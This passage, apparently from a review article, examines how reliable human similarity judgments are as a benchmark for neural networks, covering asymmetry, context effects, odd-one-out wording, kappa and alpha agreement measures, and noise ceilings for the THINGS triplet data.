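S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A ∩ B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the other two depends on only one item. In the example, North Korea has a total salience of 5 + 2 = 7 and China has 5 + 6 = 11. The first term is 1.7 × 5 = 8.5 in both directions. Subtracting 0.5 × 7 and 0.2 × 11 gives 2.8, and subtracting 0.5 × 11 and 0.2 × 7 gives 1.6, as before.

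A distance model can account for asymmetric ratings in the same way. The researcher keeps one distance for each pair, makes s(i, j) fall as that distance grows, and adds the item biases to account for direction. Asymmetric ratings refute only the claim that ratings depend on distance alone. Cycles in the asymmetries would refute the combined model too. Under that model, if people rate a as more similar to b than b to a, and b as more similar to c than c to b, they must also rate a as more similar to c than c to a.

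Johannesson tried a version with a single prominence value P for each item, in which p(i, j) = s(i, j) × P(j)/P(i). Six people rated nine countries in all 72 ordered pairs. The model's average relative error was 4%, compared with 15% for a model that predicted the average of the two directions. However, the extra values would improve the fit even if direction didn't matter, since people don't give exactly the same rating twice when the order stays the same. When Johannesson held back some of the ratings and predicted them from the rest, the model's advantage disappeared once more than about 15 of the 72 were missing.

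Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that the bias comes from crowding. If people make finer distinctions where there are many similar items, an item in a crowded region will seem further from everything else. Her formula adds a term for the density D around each item:

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + uD(x) + vD(y)

If people focus on the first item, u is larger than v, and dissimilarity should be greater when the first item is the one in the more crowded region. The early evidence came from reanalyses of existing data, in which crowded items also differed from the others in other ways. Corter therefore varied density directly. In the first of six experiments, 51 students rated 12 ellipses. Nine were the same for everyone, and the other three were clustered around one ellipse for one group and around a different ellipse for the other. Crowding didn't lower the ratings, and the small difference between the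 groups was in the opposite direction from the prediction. Two more rating experiments and two same-or-different experiments also showed no effect. Density had an effect only when people had to name the item they had seen, and Corter concluded that it affects the choice of a response rather than similarity. Density is therefore a poor explanation of asymmetric ratings.

*Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons* (Bowdle and Gentner, 1997) explains the preference for one order without assuming that similarity is asymmetric. In this account, a comparison carries information from the second item to the first. "Saddam Hussein is similar to Adolf Hitler" invites the listener to apply what they know about Hitler to Hussein. Speakers should therefore prefer the second item to be the one with the more connected body of knowledge.

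To test this, they wrote pairs of short stories that differed mainly in coherence. In one story, a monk spills his food and fasts because he thinks wasting food is a sin. In the less coherent version, he fasts without that reason. Students clearly preferred to compare the less coherent story to the more coherent one. In a later experiment, coherence predicted the preferred order better than the number of unshared attributes did. People also drew more inferences from comparisons in that order and rated them as more informative.

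This account fits Aguilar and Medin's results better than the others because it predicts a strong preference about wording without requiring any difference in ratings. It doesn't explain the confusions between letters, where nobody is making a statement, but item bias can, so the asymmetries may not all have the same explanation.

### Testing for symmetry without ratings

Researchers can also look for asymmetry in choices. Suppose someone says that an orange is more like a banana than a basketball, that a basketball is more like an orange than a banana, and that a banana is more like a basketball than an orange. No symmetric distance can produce these three answers, since they would require

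d(orange, banana) < d(orange, basketball) < d(basketball, banana) < d(banana, orange)

and the first and last distances are the same. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* turns this into an index, which is 0 if the choices are fully compatible with a symmetric distance and −0.29 before any data come in. Four people ranked visual textures, two ranked faces, and three picked the odd one out among discs of different brightness. The index was usually above −0.1 for textures and faces, and it was close to 0 for brightness. With so few people and only visual items, this doesn't tell us much about countries or words.

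The study also tested whether the judgments fit a tree. In an additive tree, the distance between two items is the length of the path along the branches between them. The contrast model is compatible with this structure when judgments are symmetric. An ultrametric tree is a strict hierarchy, in which the distance between two items depends only on how far up their branches meet. None of the full sets fitted a strict hierarchy, though faces from a single age group came closer. The fit to an additive tree varied with the items. Discs with the same surround fitted well, but when the surrounds differed, the fit depended on the person.

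Judgments can pass the symmetry test even if direction has an effect. Suppose the contrast model is right, salience adds up across features, and a person has to say whether x or y is more similar to a reference r. The similarity of x to r and the similarity of y to r both include the term −βf(R), so that term can't affect the choice. Replacing it with −αf(R) would make the formula symmetric and leave every choice the same. The test therefore can't detect the kind of asymmetry that Tversky's formula produces. This helps an evaluation based on such choices, because some symmetric measure can match all of them, although it may have to treat prominent items as less similar to everything else.

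### The country experiment with language models

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Tversky and Gati's 21 country pairs to eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They tested each model with three wordings and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), for a total of 96 combinations. They counted a combination as human-like if similarity was significantly higher with the less prominent country first and the difference disappeared when both orders appeared in the same prompt.

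Only eight or nine combinations qualified (the paper's text and table disagree). With a 5% significance threshold, about five of the 96 would pass the first test by chance. Three of the eight in the table used the wording "how similar are A and B", which gives no reason to focus on either country. The second test also assumes that people would give equal ratings if they saw both orders together, which is doubtful because that is the one condition in which Aguilar and Medin found that ratings differed.

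So these results, from models long since replaced, are weak evidence that language models shared a human asymmetry. They also concern the ratings models write when prompted, not similarities computed from the models' embeddings.

### What a symmetric measure loses

The loss is probably small for a correlation across a whole table. Tversky and Gati's average ratings ran from 3.4 to 17.0 with the more prominent country first, so a shift of 0.42 would barely affect the overall pattern. But order can change which of two closely rated pairs is more similar. With the more prominent country first, England and Ireland (13.3) were rated slightly more similar than China and North Korea (13.1). With the less prominent country first, China and North Korea were rated more similar, at about 14.2 against 13.4. An evaluation based on which of two pairs is more similar could therefore mark the same network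 right or wrong depending on the order in the question.

Averaging both directions is enough when the researcher only wants to know how close two items are. In the worked example, the average of 2.8 and 1.6 is 2.2, which is what the contrast model gives if α and β are both 0.35. Peterson and his co-authors used sets of 120 photographs, and rating every pair in a set in both orders would take 14,280 questions per judge instead of 7,140. Randomising the order for each judge, or asking how similar the two items are to each other, would take fewer questions. The order shouldn't be fixed, because if the famous item always comes second, pairs that differ in fame may get slightly higher ratings, and there would be no ratings in the opposite order to average them with.

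Averaging removes the effect of direction but not necessarily the item biases. In the example, the averaged rating of 2.2 is the symmetric part, 8.5, minus 0.35 × (7 + 11), so two countries with many salient attributes will score lower than two obscure ones that share just as much. A network could disagree with the averaged ratings because of prominence alone. In Johannesson's version, the biases cancel if the researcher takes the geometric mean of the two ratings instead of the arithmetic mean.

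Neither kind of average helps a researcher who wants to study direction. People say "tiger" when asked for a word that goes with "leopard" more often than they say "leopard" when asked for a word that goes with "tiger". Cosine similarity can't predict both frequencies because it gives a pair the same score in either direction.

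## Does similarity change with context and instructions?

Tversky argued that how similar people judge two things to be depends on the other options, whereas a fixed table of similarities gives each pair one score. When he asked people which of Sweden, Hungary and Poland was most similar to Austria, they tended to choose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they tended to choose Hungary.

Later experiments have made this well-known effect seem much less certain. If the other items do matter this much, a network can disagree with people about a pair just because of what else people saw on the screen.

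### The diagnosticity effect

Tversky thought that people spontaneously sort the items in front of them into groups, and then give more weight to the attributes that separate the groups. Being real doesn't help sort a list of actual animals, but it does once the list includes a centaur and a mermaid. Likewise, when Poland is one of the countries, it is natural to group it with Hungary, since both were then communist, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, it is natural to group the two Scandinavian countries, Norway and Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. Tversky called an attribute's usefulness for sorting its diagnosticity, and the resulting change in similarity is the diagnosticity effect.

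His simplest test used drawings of four faces: one neutral, one frowning, one smiling, and a fourth that either smiled or frowned. When the fourth face smiled, most people paired the two smiling faces and put the neutral face with the frowning one. When it frowned, most paired the neutral face with the smiling one. Another 50 people then chose the face most similar to the neutral face. They chose the original frowning face 32 percentage points more often when the fourth face smiled, and the original smiling face 38 points more often when the fourth face frowned.

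Tversky and Gati repeated the test with 20 sets of countries. Replacing one country in a set changed how people sorted the others by an average of 61 points, but changed which country they ranked as most similar by only 11 points. In their table, replacing Poland with Norway cut Sweden's share by 3 points and raised Hungary's by 15.

### Split votes

Choices can shift like this even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed. Evers and Lakens (2014) explain this problem, which Medin, Goldstone and Markman raised in 1995, in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people always find a neutral face more like a frowning one, and the other 50 always find it more like a smiling one. If there are two smiling faces to choose from, the second group must split its votes between them.

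| | Fourth face smiles | Fourth face frowns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the original frowning face | 50 | 25 |
| Choose the original smiling face | 25 | 50 |
| Choose the fourth face | 25 | 25 |
| Rank the original frowning face above the original smiling one | 50 | 50 |

The frowning face loses half its votes when a second frowning face appears, as Tversky's theory predicts. But this is a substitution effect, because the two frowning faces split the votes. The last row shows how to rule it out. If people rank all three faces, the researcher can ignore the added face and count how many people ranked the original frowning face above the original smiling one. Only a real change in similarity should alter that count. Tversky and Gati asked for rankings of the countries but analysed only the top choice.

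Vote splitting could fully explain the published percentages. When the options were England, Syria and Iran, 37.5% of students ranked England as most similar to Israel, 25% Syria and 37.5% Iran. When France replaced Syria, the figures were 24.2% for England, 30.3% for France and 45.5% for Iran. In both groups, 45% of students could have thought England was more similar to Israel than Iran was. The percentages would then match exactly if Syria took 7.5 percentage points from those students and 17.5 from the rest, while France took 20.8 and 9.5.

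Another set is harder to explain this way. When people chose the country most similar to Portugal and Spain, 45% chose France over Argentina and Brazil. When Belgium replaced Argentina, only 32% chose France or Belgium, and 68% chose Brazil. If preferences were fixed, at least 45% of the first group and at most 32% of the second would prefer France to Brazil. But each group had only 29 students, so the 13-point gap is about four people.

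Evers and Lakens ran four preregistered studies. People first chose the most similar of three items and then ranked all three. The table gives the average shift in percentage points, where positive numbers are shifts in the direction Tversky predicted.

| Study | Participants in the similarity task | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, on paper | 254 Dutch students | −2.8 | −2.9 |
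| Faces, online | 202 American workers | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries, on paper | 198 Dutch students | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, online | 201 American workers | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Across the four studies, the effect on choices was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.43. The effect on rankings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25. So Evers and Lakens reproduced a smaller version of Tversky's result, but found no reliable effect when they used rankings to remove vote splitting.

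The online study with faces is an exception, and Evers and Lakens have no clear explanation for it. They suggest that diagnosticity might affect only attributes people can see, such as the shape of a mouth. Tversky's own result for faces was also large enough to remain under a test that overcorrects for vote splitting. However, the Dutch students saw the same faces and sorted them as expected, but their similarity judgments didn't follow those groupings. The interval for rankings is compatible with a small effect, but not with one large enough to justify the fame of the Austrian example.

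Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, avoided vote splitting in another way, by making the third option so poor a match that people chose it less than 1% of the time. Changing it still affected choices between the other two, but only by one or two percentage points, and the direction didn't fit Tversky's explanation. For example, the third face and one of the other options might both smile when the target face didn't. Under Tversky's explanation, people should group the two smiling faces together and so choose the smiling option less often. Instead, they chose it slightly more often than its rival, by 50.2% to 49.0%. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that people give extra weight to the properties on which the options vary most, rather than to those that would sort the items into groups.

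### When a worse option helps its neighbour

Yearsley and colleagues think the diagnosticity effect is hard to reproduce because it competes with an opposite one, the attraction effect, in which adding an option makes people more likely to choose the item it resembles. The attraction effect is well known in consumer research. For example, adding a slightly worse restaurant to a set of choices can make a similar but better one more popular.

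They looked for both effects in one experiment, using spirals that differed only in size, each 10% larger than the last. The 210 participants chose which of three spirals was most similar to a target. Two options were equally far from the target, one smaller and one larger, so a fixed measure of similarity predicts a tie between them. The third, the distractor, varied in size from trial to trial.

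When the two options were four steps from the target, people's choices depended on the distractor's distance from the target. They mostly chose the distractor when it was only one step away. When it was two to four steps away, they chose the option on its side less often than the one on the other side, as the diagnosticity effect predicts. At six or more steps, the distractor was clearly a worse match than the option on its side, and that option became the most popular of the three.

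A second experiment with 210 people used vertical lines. The same reversal appeared when the distractor was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter. For shorter distractors, people's judgments also failed a check that the steps looked equally large, so this half of the experiment isn't very informative.

The evidence is better for attraction than for diagnosticity. These were choices rather than rankings, so vote splitting could produce the first half of the pattern. It can't produce the second half, because a worse option may take votes from its neighbour but has no reason to add any. Tversky's theory has trouble here too, since it predicts the same shift whether the distractor is better or worse than the option it resembles. Yearsley and colleagues propose a formula with a term for each kind of influence:

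Sim(A, T; context) = Sim(A, T) + α × Focusing − β × Distracting

Here T is the target and A is one of the options. Some context items help people think of what A and T share, as elephants might when someone compares hyenas with lions. Others interrupt the comparison and lower the similarity. The weights α and β are free parameters, so the formula can fit either effect.

Competition may well explain some of the failed replications, but the country data don't offer much support for it. If some sets of countries produced attraction and others diagnosticity, each set should tend toward the same effect in both country studies. Evers and Lakens found no such consistency, although Dutch students and American workers may associate different things with a country like Luxembourg.

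### The rest of the list

The other pairs in a session can also affect similarity ratings. Tversky and Gati had people rate the similarity of neighbouring countries on a 20-point scale. Some saw only American pairs, such as Peru and Ecuador, some saw only European pairs, and others saw a mixture. Average ratings were 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists. Tversky called this the extension effect. In his view, being South American doesn't distinguish between countries when the whole list is South American, but it counts as a similarity once the list includes European countries.

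Many results of this kind could also arise because people tend to use the whole rating scale. For example, they may rate a violin and a harp as more similar after seeing a violin compared with a clarinet. Tversky and Gati avoided this by never pairing countries from different continents. But the increase they found was uneven, averaging 1.0 point for the eight American pairs and only 0.14 for the eight European ones. Four of the European pairs got lower ratings in the mixed lists, and the rating for Sweden and Norway fell from 17.1 to 15.0.

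Whatever the cause, a rating of 15 from an all-European list may not mean the same as a 15 from a mixed one. A researcher who merges ratings from the two lists into one table could create differences unrelated to the countries.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Goldstone and colleagues found that people's choices can form a circle even when the reference item stays the same, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A as more similar to it. This is a more basic problem for fixed similarities, because no fixed set of similarities to that item, symmetric or not, can produce such a circle. The earlier circle, with the orange, banana and basketball, used a different reference item each time, so it ruled out only symmetric measures.

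Fifty-eight students saw a reference wedge and judged which of two others was more similar to it. The wedges varied in size, colour and angle. The table shows how many steps each option was from the reference wedge.

| Option | Size | Colour | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A is slightly closer than B in size and colour, but B is much closer in angle. Someone who goes by the largest advantage will choose B over A. The same rule favours C over B, because of colour, and A over C, because of size, so the three choices form a cycle. Students followed the rule in 61% of their choices. In all three comparisons, 25 of the 58 students chose the favoured option more than half the time. Another eight chose the other option more than half the time in all three, which produces the opposite cycle.

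This shows that the weights can change from one choice to the next, but not that they often do. Goldstone and colleagues adjusted the wedges throughout the experiment so that size, colour and angle mattered about equally to each student. In pilot tests without the adjustment, they found no circles.

They also found that people can overlook a property until something draws attention to it. Students rated how similar the drawings in each of two pairs were, from 1 to 550. One pair differed in a single obvious way, such as orientation. The other had the same difference plus a slight one, such as thicker lines. Students who saw both pairs at once rated the first pair clearly higher, at 274 against 224. Students who saw them separately rated them almost equally, at 265 and 259. Apparently these students didn't think of line thickness as a way drawings could be alike. A network that represents line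 thickness would therefore match people's side-by-side judgments but look wrong when scored against their separate ones.

Goldstone and colleagues reject the conclusion that the right context can make any two things as similar as one likes. Tversky and Gati called the context effects they found "relatively small" and thought that ignoring context might often be a good first approximation. That seems right for a correlation over thousands of pairs, but ignoring context is less safe in evaluations that use close triplets, which researchers choose when they want to separate two rival models.

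### "Similar" and "different"

The wording of the question also matters. One would expect asking about difference instead of similarity to reverse the answers. Tversky and Gati found almost exactly this for 21 pairs of countries, where average ratings of similarity and difference correlated at −0.98.

They then looked for cases where judgments of similarity and difference are not opposites. In each of 20 trials, students saw a well-known pair of countries and a less well-known pair. One group of 30 chose the more similar pair, and another group of 30 chose the more different pair. If the two judgments were opposites, the percentages choosing the well-known pair should add up to 100. On average, 59.1% chose the well-known pair as more similar and 54.4% chose it as more different, which adds up to 113.5. For example, 66.7% of the first group thought West and East Germany were more similar than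 Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% of the second group thought they were more different.

This makes sense if people give shared attributes more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. The students knew a lot about the two Germanys, so they could think of many attributes the countries shared and many they didn't.

The odd-one-out task asks people which of three items differs most from the other two, but researchers use the answers as similarity judgments. This is harmless if difference is the exact opposite of similarity, because removing the item with the largest total difference from the other two always leaves the pair that differs least. But if people weight features differently when judging difference than when judging similarity, the remaining pair may not be the one they would judge most similar.

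As an invented example, suppose a scooter has 6 attributes, a bicycle has the same 6 plus 4 more, and a motorbike has those 10 plus 9 more. Suppose also that shared attributes count double in judgments of similarity and half in judgments of difference.

| Pair | Shared | Unshared | Similarity (2 × shared − unshared) | Difference (unshared − 0.5 × shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter, bicycle | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
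| Bicycle, motorbike | 10 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Scooter, motorbike | 6 | 13 | −1 | 10 |

This person picks the bicycle and the motorbike when asked for the two most similar items. But they pick the motorbike when asked for the odd one out, because its differences add up to 14, leaving the scooter with the bicycle. People may therefore pick items with many unique attributes as the odd one out more often than the items' similarities would suggest.

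Such reversals are probably rare, given the correlation of −0.98, and Tversky and Gati had to choose their pairs carefully to find them. But researchers use both wordings. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, people selected the most dissimilar of three images, while the network's answer came from its most similar pair. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, people selected the two most similar items. It would be sensible to check that the wordings give the same answers before pooling data from such studies.

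The kind of task may also affect similarity judgments. Hebart and colleagues gave eight similarity tasks to 100 people each and found that the tasks fell into three types, one of which mainly captured visual features.

### Averaging over contexts

Large collections of triplets, such as the one used in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, average out the context because researchers count how often people keep two images together across many third images. Varying the third image lets different properties affect people's choices, which is why *Core dimensions of human material perception* uses this method to find the properties behind people's judgments of materials.

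The choice of pool can change the average a lot, though. Suppose people keep an orange and a basketball together 80% of the time when the third item is a tool, and 20% of the time when it is another fruit. The similarity of the orange and the basketball is 0.5 if the pool has equal numbers of tools and fruits, but 0.26 if nine in ten of the other items are fruits. A researcher who adds 50 fruits to a collection therefore changes the "ground truth" for pairs already in it.

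The average may also not match any actual context. In the example, the true rate at which people kept the orange and the basketball together was always 80% or 20%, but the average is 50%. A network can still score well against the average, but the score can't show whether it distinguishes the contexts in which the two go together.

### Stating the respect

Researchers can instead tell people which respect to use when comparing items, but they disagree about whether they should. *From photos to sketches* gave participants no guidance on how to find the odd one out, so as not to influence their answers. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* ran the task twice, asking 21 people which item "looks different" and another 21 which was "conceptually different".

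*Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* gave people more detailed instructions for appearance, concept and context. For appearance, it suggested thinking about size, colour and shape. For concept, it suggested thinking about what each item was for and how one would interact with it. For context, people picked the two items they would be most likely to find together. With a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the correct answer was the chick and the tractor, which both belong on a farm.

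The instructions clearly had an effect. When people judged the same respect, the tables from pictures and from written names were close. But even after worked examples and practice with feedback, 67 of the 695 participants got more than three of five obvious questions wrong, and the researchers excluded them. There may be a limit to how well instructions can work, since Goldstone and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept using overall similarity after being told to compare specific properties.

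Researchers have done something similar with language. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, objected to the usual practice of asking people how similar two sentences are without saying in what respect. They write the overall similarity of sentences s₁ and s₂ as a weighted sum:

sim(s₁, s₂) = w₁ sim₁(s₁, s₂) + w₂ sim₂(s₁, s₂) + …

Each term is the similarity in one respect, and the weights add up to 1. When nobody states the respect, each judge chooses the weights privately.

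Deshpande and colleagues collected 18,908 similarity judgments, each made under a stated condition. They paired captions of similar-looking photographs, and workers wrote one condition under which the two sentences were similar and another under which they weren't. Other workers then scored the similarity from 1 to 5. For a sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer, the score was 5 for "the base of the object", because both stand on a board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled". On 100 examples with three judges each, agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

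A later check was less encouraging. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, had people relabel 150 examples using the original guidelines, and only 40% of the new scores matched the old ones exactly. Four researchers and graduate students then relabelled the whole validation set of 2,834 examples under stricter rules. They found four common problems:

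- Some conditions allow only two answers. Two scenes either have the same number of people or they don't, so a five-point scale makes little sense.
- Some conditions don't name a respect. "The table" could mean the type of table, its size or its shape.
- Judges differ in how much they infer. One caption mentions a toilet and a sink but never says "bathroom", so judges may disagree about whether it states the type of room.
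- Some sentences lack the information. Nobody can compare the colours of two cats if one sentence doesn't give a colour.

The new labels differed from the old ones on 55% of the examples, and Tu and colleagues removed 214 examples as invalid. They call the 55% an error rate, which is too harsh because some of the changes follow from their new rules. For instance, yes-or-no conditions could no longer receive a 2 or a 4. But the new rules can't explain the poor match on the first 150 examples, which the relabellers labelled under the original guidelines.

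Faults in the ground truth may also explain part of the models' low early scores, which looked like a failure to understand conditions. In 2023, no model that Deshpande and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, reached a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores. The original labels correlated at only 0.49 with the new ones. Tu and colleagues got 0.55 by having GPT-3.5 answer each condition as a question ("What is the room type?") and computing the cosine similarity between the two answers.

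Telling judges which respect to compare items in therefore helps only if the respect is specific enough for different judges to apply it in the same way. When it is very specific, such as the number of people, the question is hardly about similarity any more, as Goodman would have expected.

### Letting the network's similarities change

Researchers can also keep the context and give it to the model. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, do this with a context image c. They first adjust each network's embeddings to fit human judgments and scale them to length 1. The similarity of images i and j is then

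s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted embeddings and A_c is a table of weights that a small extra network computes from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, it can strengthen some directions in the space and weaken others.

In one example, the images are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. With a deer as the context, it picks the canoe, as the human participant did, because the other two images contain animals.

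Born and colleagues tested three image networks, each in its original form and in a version that other researchers had trained to match human similarity judgments. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each model predicted. Guessing would predict 33%.

| Network | Unadjusted | Adjusted, no context | Adjusted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
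| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Adding context improved every network by about 7 to 10 percentage points. For the human-aligned versions, this was several times the gain from the adjustment without context.

But the people in this dataset saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then turned each answer into six triplets, which the participants never saw. Each triplet contained the two chosen images and one of the six unchosen images, which became the "odd one out". As Born and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the unchosen one, which the task didn't require. If the central image was a deer, someone might choose a dog because it is also an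 animal, and a forest because deer live there.

The comparison also favors the context-sensitive model, because the other model isn't given the central image, which was part of the question. Born and colleagues didn't test a simpler model that computes a fixed cosine between the central image and each of the three others and discards the least similar. That model would use the context without changing any similarities. The reported gains therefore show that a model needs the full question, but they don't show how far the similarity between the other images depends on the central one.

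## How is agreement between judges measured, and how high is it?

People given the same items and instructions sometimes disagree about similarity, and one person may answer the same question differently a minute later. A network can't match inconsistent judgments perfectly, so researchers need to know how consistent the judgments are to interpret its score. They can measure whether one person repeats an answer, whether two people give the same answer, or whether the averages of two groups match. These measures can give very different results. For one widely used set of word pairs, two people's ratings correlate at about 0.6, while the average ratings of two groups of 13 people correlate at 0.94.

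One person's consistency is also a poor guide to agreement between people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two texts were in form, in meaning and overall. Some pairs came up again in reverse order, and people repeated their rating for meaning in 19 of 24 cases, for form in 18 and for overall similarity in 16. But agreement between people was lowest for meaning, at 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.61 for form.

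### Agreement beyond chance

In that study, two people's ratings of meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time. Two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time, and more often if both favoured the same few ratings, so researchers usually correct for chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa does this for two judges who sort the same items into categories. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

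κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose Ann and Ben label 100 pairs of objects as "similar" or "not similar". Ann says "similar" 80 times, Ben says it 40 times, and they agree on 60 pairs. Given how often each uses the two labels, chance agreement is (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.44. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.44)/0.56, or 0.29.

Krippendorff's alpha, the measure in the study of texts, starts from disagreement:

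α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between answers about the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between answers drawn at random from all judges' answers about all items. For Ann and Ben, D_o is 0.40 and D_e is about 0.48, so alpha is only 0.17. Alpha differs from kappa here because it treats judges as interchangeable, as *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) points out. Ann says "similar" more readily than Ben, which alpha counts as disagreement but kappa allows for in its chance term.

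Kappa is useful for testing whether two particular judges agree more than chance would predict, given how often each uses each label. Alpha is better for testing whether it matters which members of a crowd answered. It also works with any number of judges, missing answers, and ratings where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

Journals often expect a kappa of at least 0.6, following a 1977 scale that calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Wong and colleagues think this is too rigid for subjective questions and diverse crowds. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If two judges agree on 90 of 100 pairs and each calls half the pairs similar, kappa is 0.8. If each calls only five pairs similar, and never the same pair, they still agree on 90 pairs, but kappa is −0.05. That low value is reasonable, since they never agree that a pair is similar,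 but the dependence makes kappas from different sets of items hard to compare.

### The best possible score on a triplet

Suppose people see a knife, a table and a candelabra, and 60% pick the candelabra as the odd one out, 30% the knife and 10% the table. Two people chosen at random will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. With three items, chance agreement is one third, so kappa is (0.46 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.19, which is "slight" agreement on the 1977 scale.

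A model can do better than 46% because it doesn't have to vary its answers as people do. It does best by always picking the candelabra, which matches 60% of people, and this is the noise ceiling for the triplet. For a whole set of triplets, the ceiling is the average share of people who choose the most popular item. A model that averaged 55% on triplets like this one would agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but would still be below the ceiling.

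The 46% agreement could arise because individuals waver or because they hold different views. If everyone wavers with the same probabilities, a person who answers twice will repeat their choice 46% of the time. If instead 60% of people always pick the candelabra, 30% always the knife and 10% always the table, everyone will repeat their choice. In both cases, a model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 60% of the choices. But in the second case, a model told who was answering could get every answer right.

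In practice, researchers don't know the true percentages and have to estimate them from repeated answers. With few repeats, the estimated ceiling comes out too high. The true ceiling for this triplet is 60%, but with a single answer the most popular item always has 100% of the votes, so the estimate is 100%. Two answers match 46% of the time, giving an estimate of 100%, and differ 54% of the time, giving an estimate of 50%, so the average estimate is 73%. The table continues the calculation.

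| Answers collected | Average estimate of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 25 | 60% |

The error arises because the researcher uses the same answers to find the favourite and to measure its popularity, so an item that gets a few extra votes by luck may become the favourite. The problem is worst when opinion is evenly divided. If three items are equally popular, the leading item will still get about 43% of 25 answers on average.

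Researchers can avoid this by using half the answers to find the favourite and the other half to measure its popularity. This estimate tends to be too low, because the favourite in the first half is sometimes not the true favourite. With one answer in each half, the estimate averages 46% for the candelabra triplet. Reporting both estimates at least gives a range.

In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, participants chose between two options, and each question received four answers. All four agreed on 47% of the questions, three agreed on 36%, and the rest were tied, so the paper describes responses as consistent in 83% of cases. With so few answers per question, this measure can make agreement look high, since at least three of four would agree 62.5% of the time if people chose at random. The 47% is better evidence of consistency, because all four would agree by chance only 12.5% of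 the time.

Brain researchers have the same problem when they estimate noise ceilings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) tested several estimators on artificial data with a known ceiling. Two overestimated the ceiling when it was low and there were few repeats, but the error disappeared as repeats increased.

### How consistent are the THINGS judgments?

The THINGS collection of odd-one-out judgments about objects grew in two stages. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) reported the first 1.45 million judgments (1.46 million in later counts) in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. They had already removed 8.65% of the answers because workers responded unusually fast, favoured certain responses or left answers blank.

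They chose these triplets at random, so few came up more than once, and the main collection provides little evidence of whether people would agree on the same triplet. To measure agreement, they collected 25 answers to each of another 1,000 triplets. After the same quality checks, 614 triplets still had at least 20 answers, and the noise ceiling was 67.3%. Muttenthaler and colleagues give 67.2% for what appears to be the same set of repeats, and Hebart and colleagues give 68.9%.

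When Hebart and colleagues expanded the collection to 4.70 million judgments, they added two sets of repeats with about 40 answers per triplet. The ceilings were 68.7% and 67.7%, so data quality does not seem to have declined over the years of collection. They say their method slightly overestimates the ceiling because it always uses the most common answer in the sample.

Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, and these people made the same choice 86.3% of the time. But the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, which is roughly a minute at the typical speed of about three seconds per answer, so people may have remembered their first choice. The researchers treat the figure as an upper bound. The data don't show how often people would make the same choice a week later.

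The 68% is the share of people who choose the most popular answer, and two people agree less often than that unless the votes are unanimous or tied. With a ceiling of 67.7%, two people could agree as little as 51% of the time, which would happen if every triplet had the same split and the remaining votes were evenly divided. The gap between how often people agree with themselves (86%) and with others could therefore be up to 35 points, rather than the 18 points given by subtracting 68 from 86.

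A small error in the ceiling can change how impressive a model looks. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the THINGS judgments and reported that it reached 89.2% of the ceiling after subtracting chance from both figures. This corresponds to an accuracy of 64.0%:

(64.0 − 33.3) / (67.7 − 33.3) = 0.89

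The same accuracy is 95% of the ceiling when chance is not subtracted. The chance-corrected figure would also be 95% if the true ceiling were two points lower.

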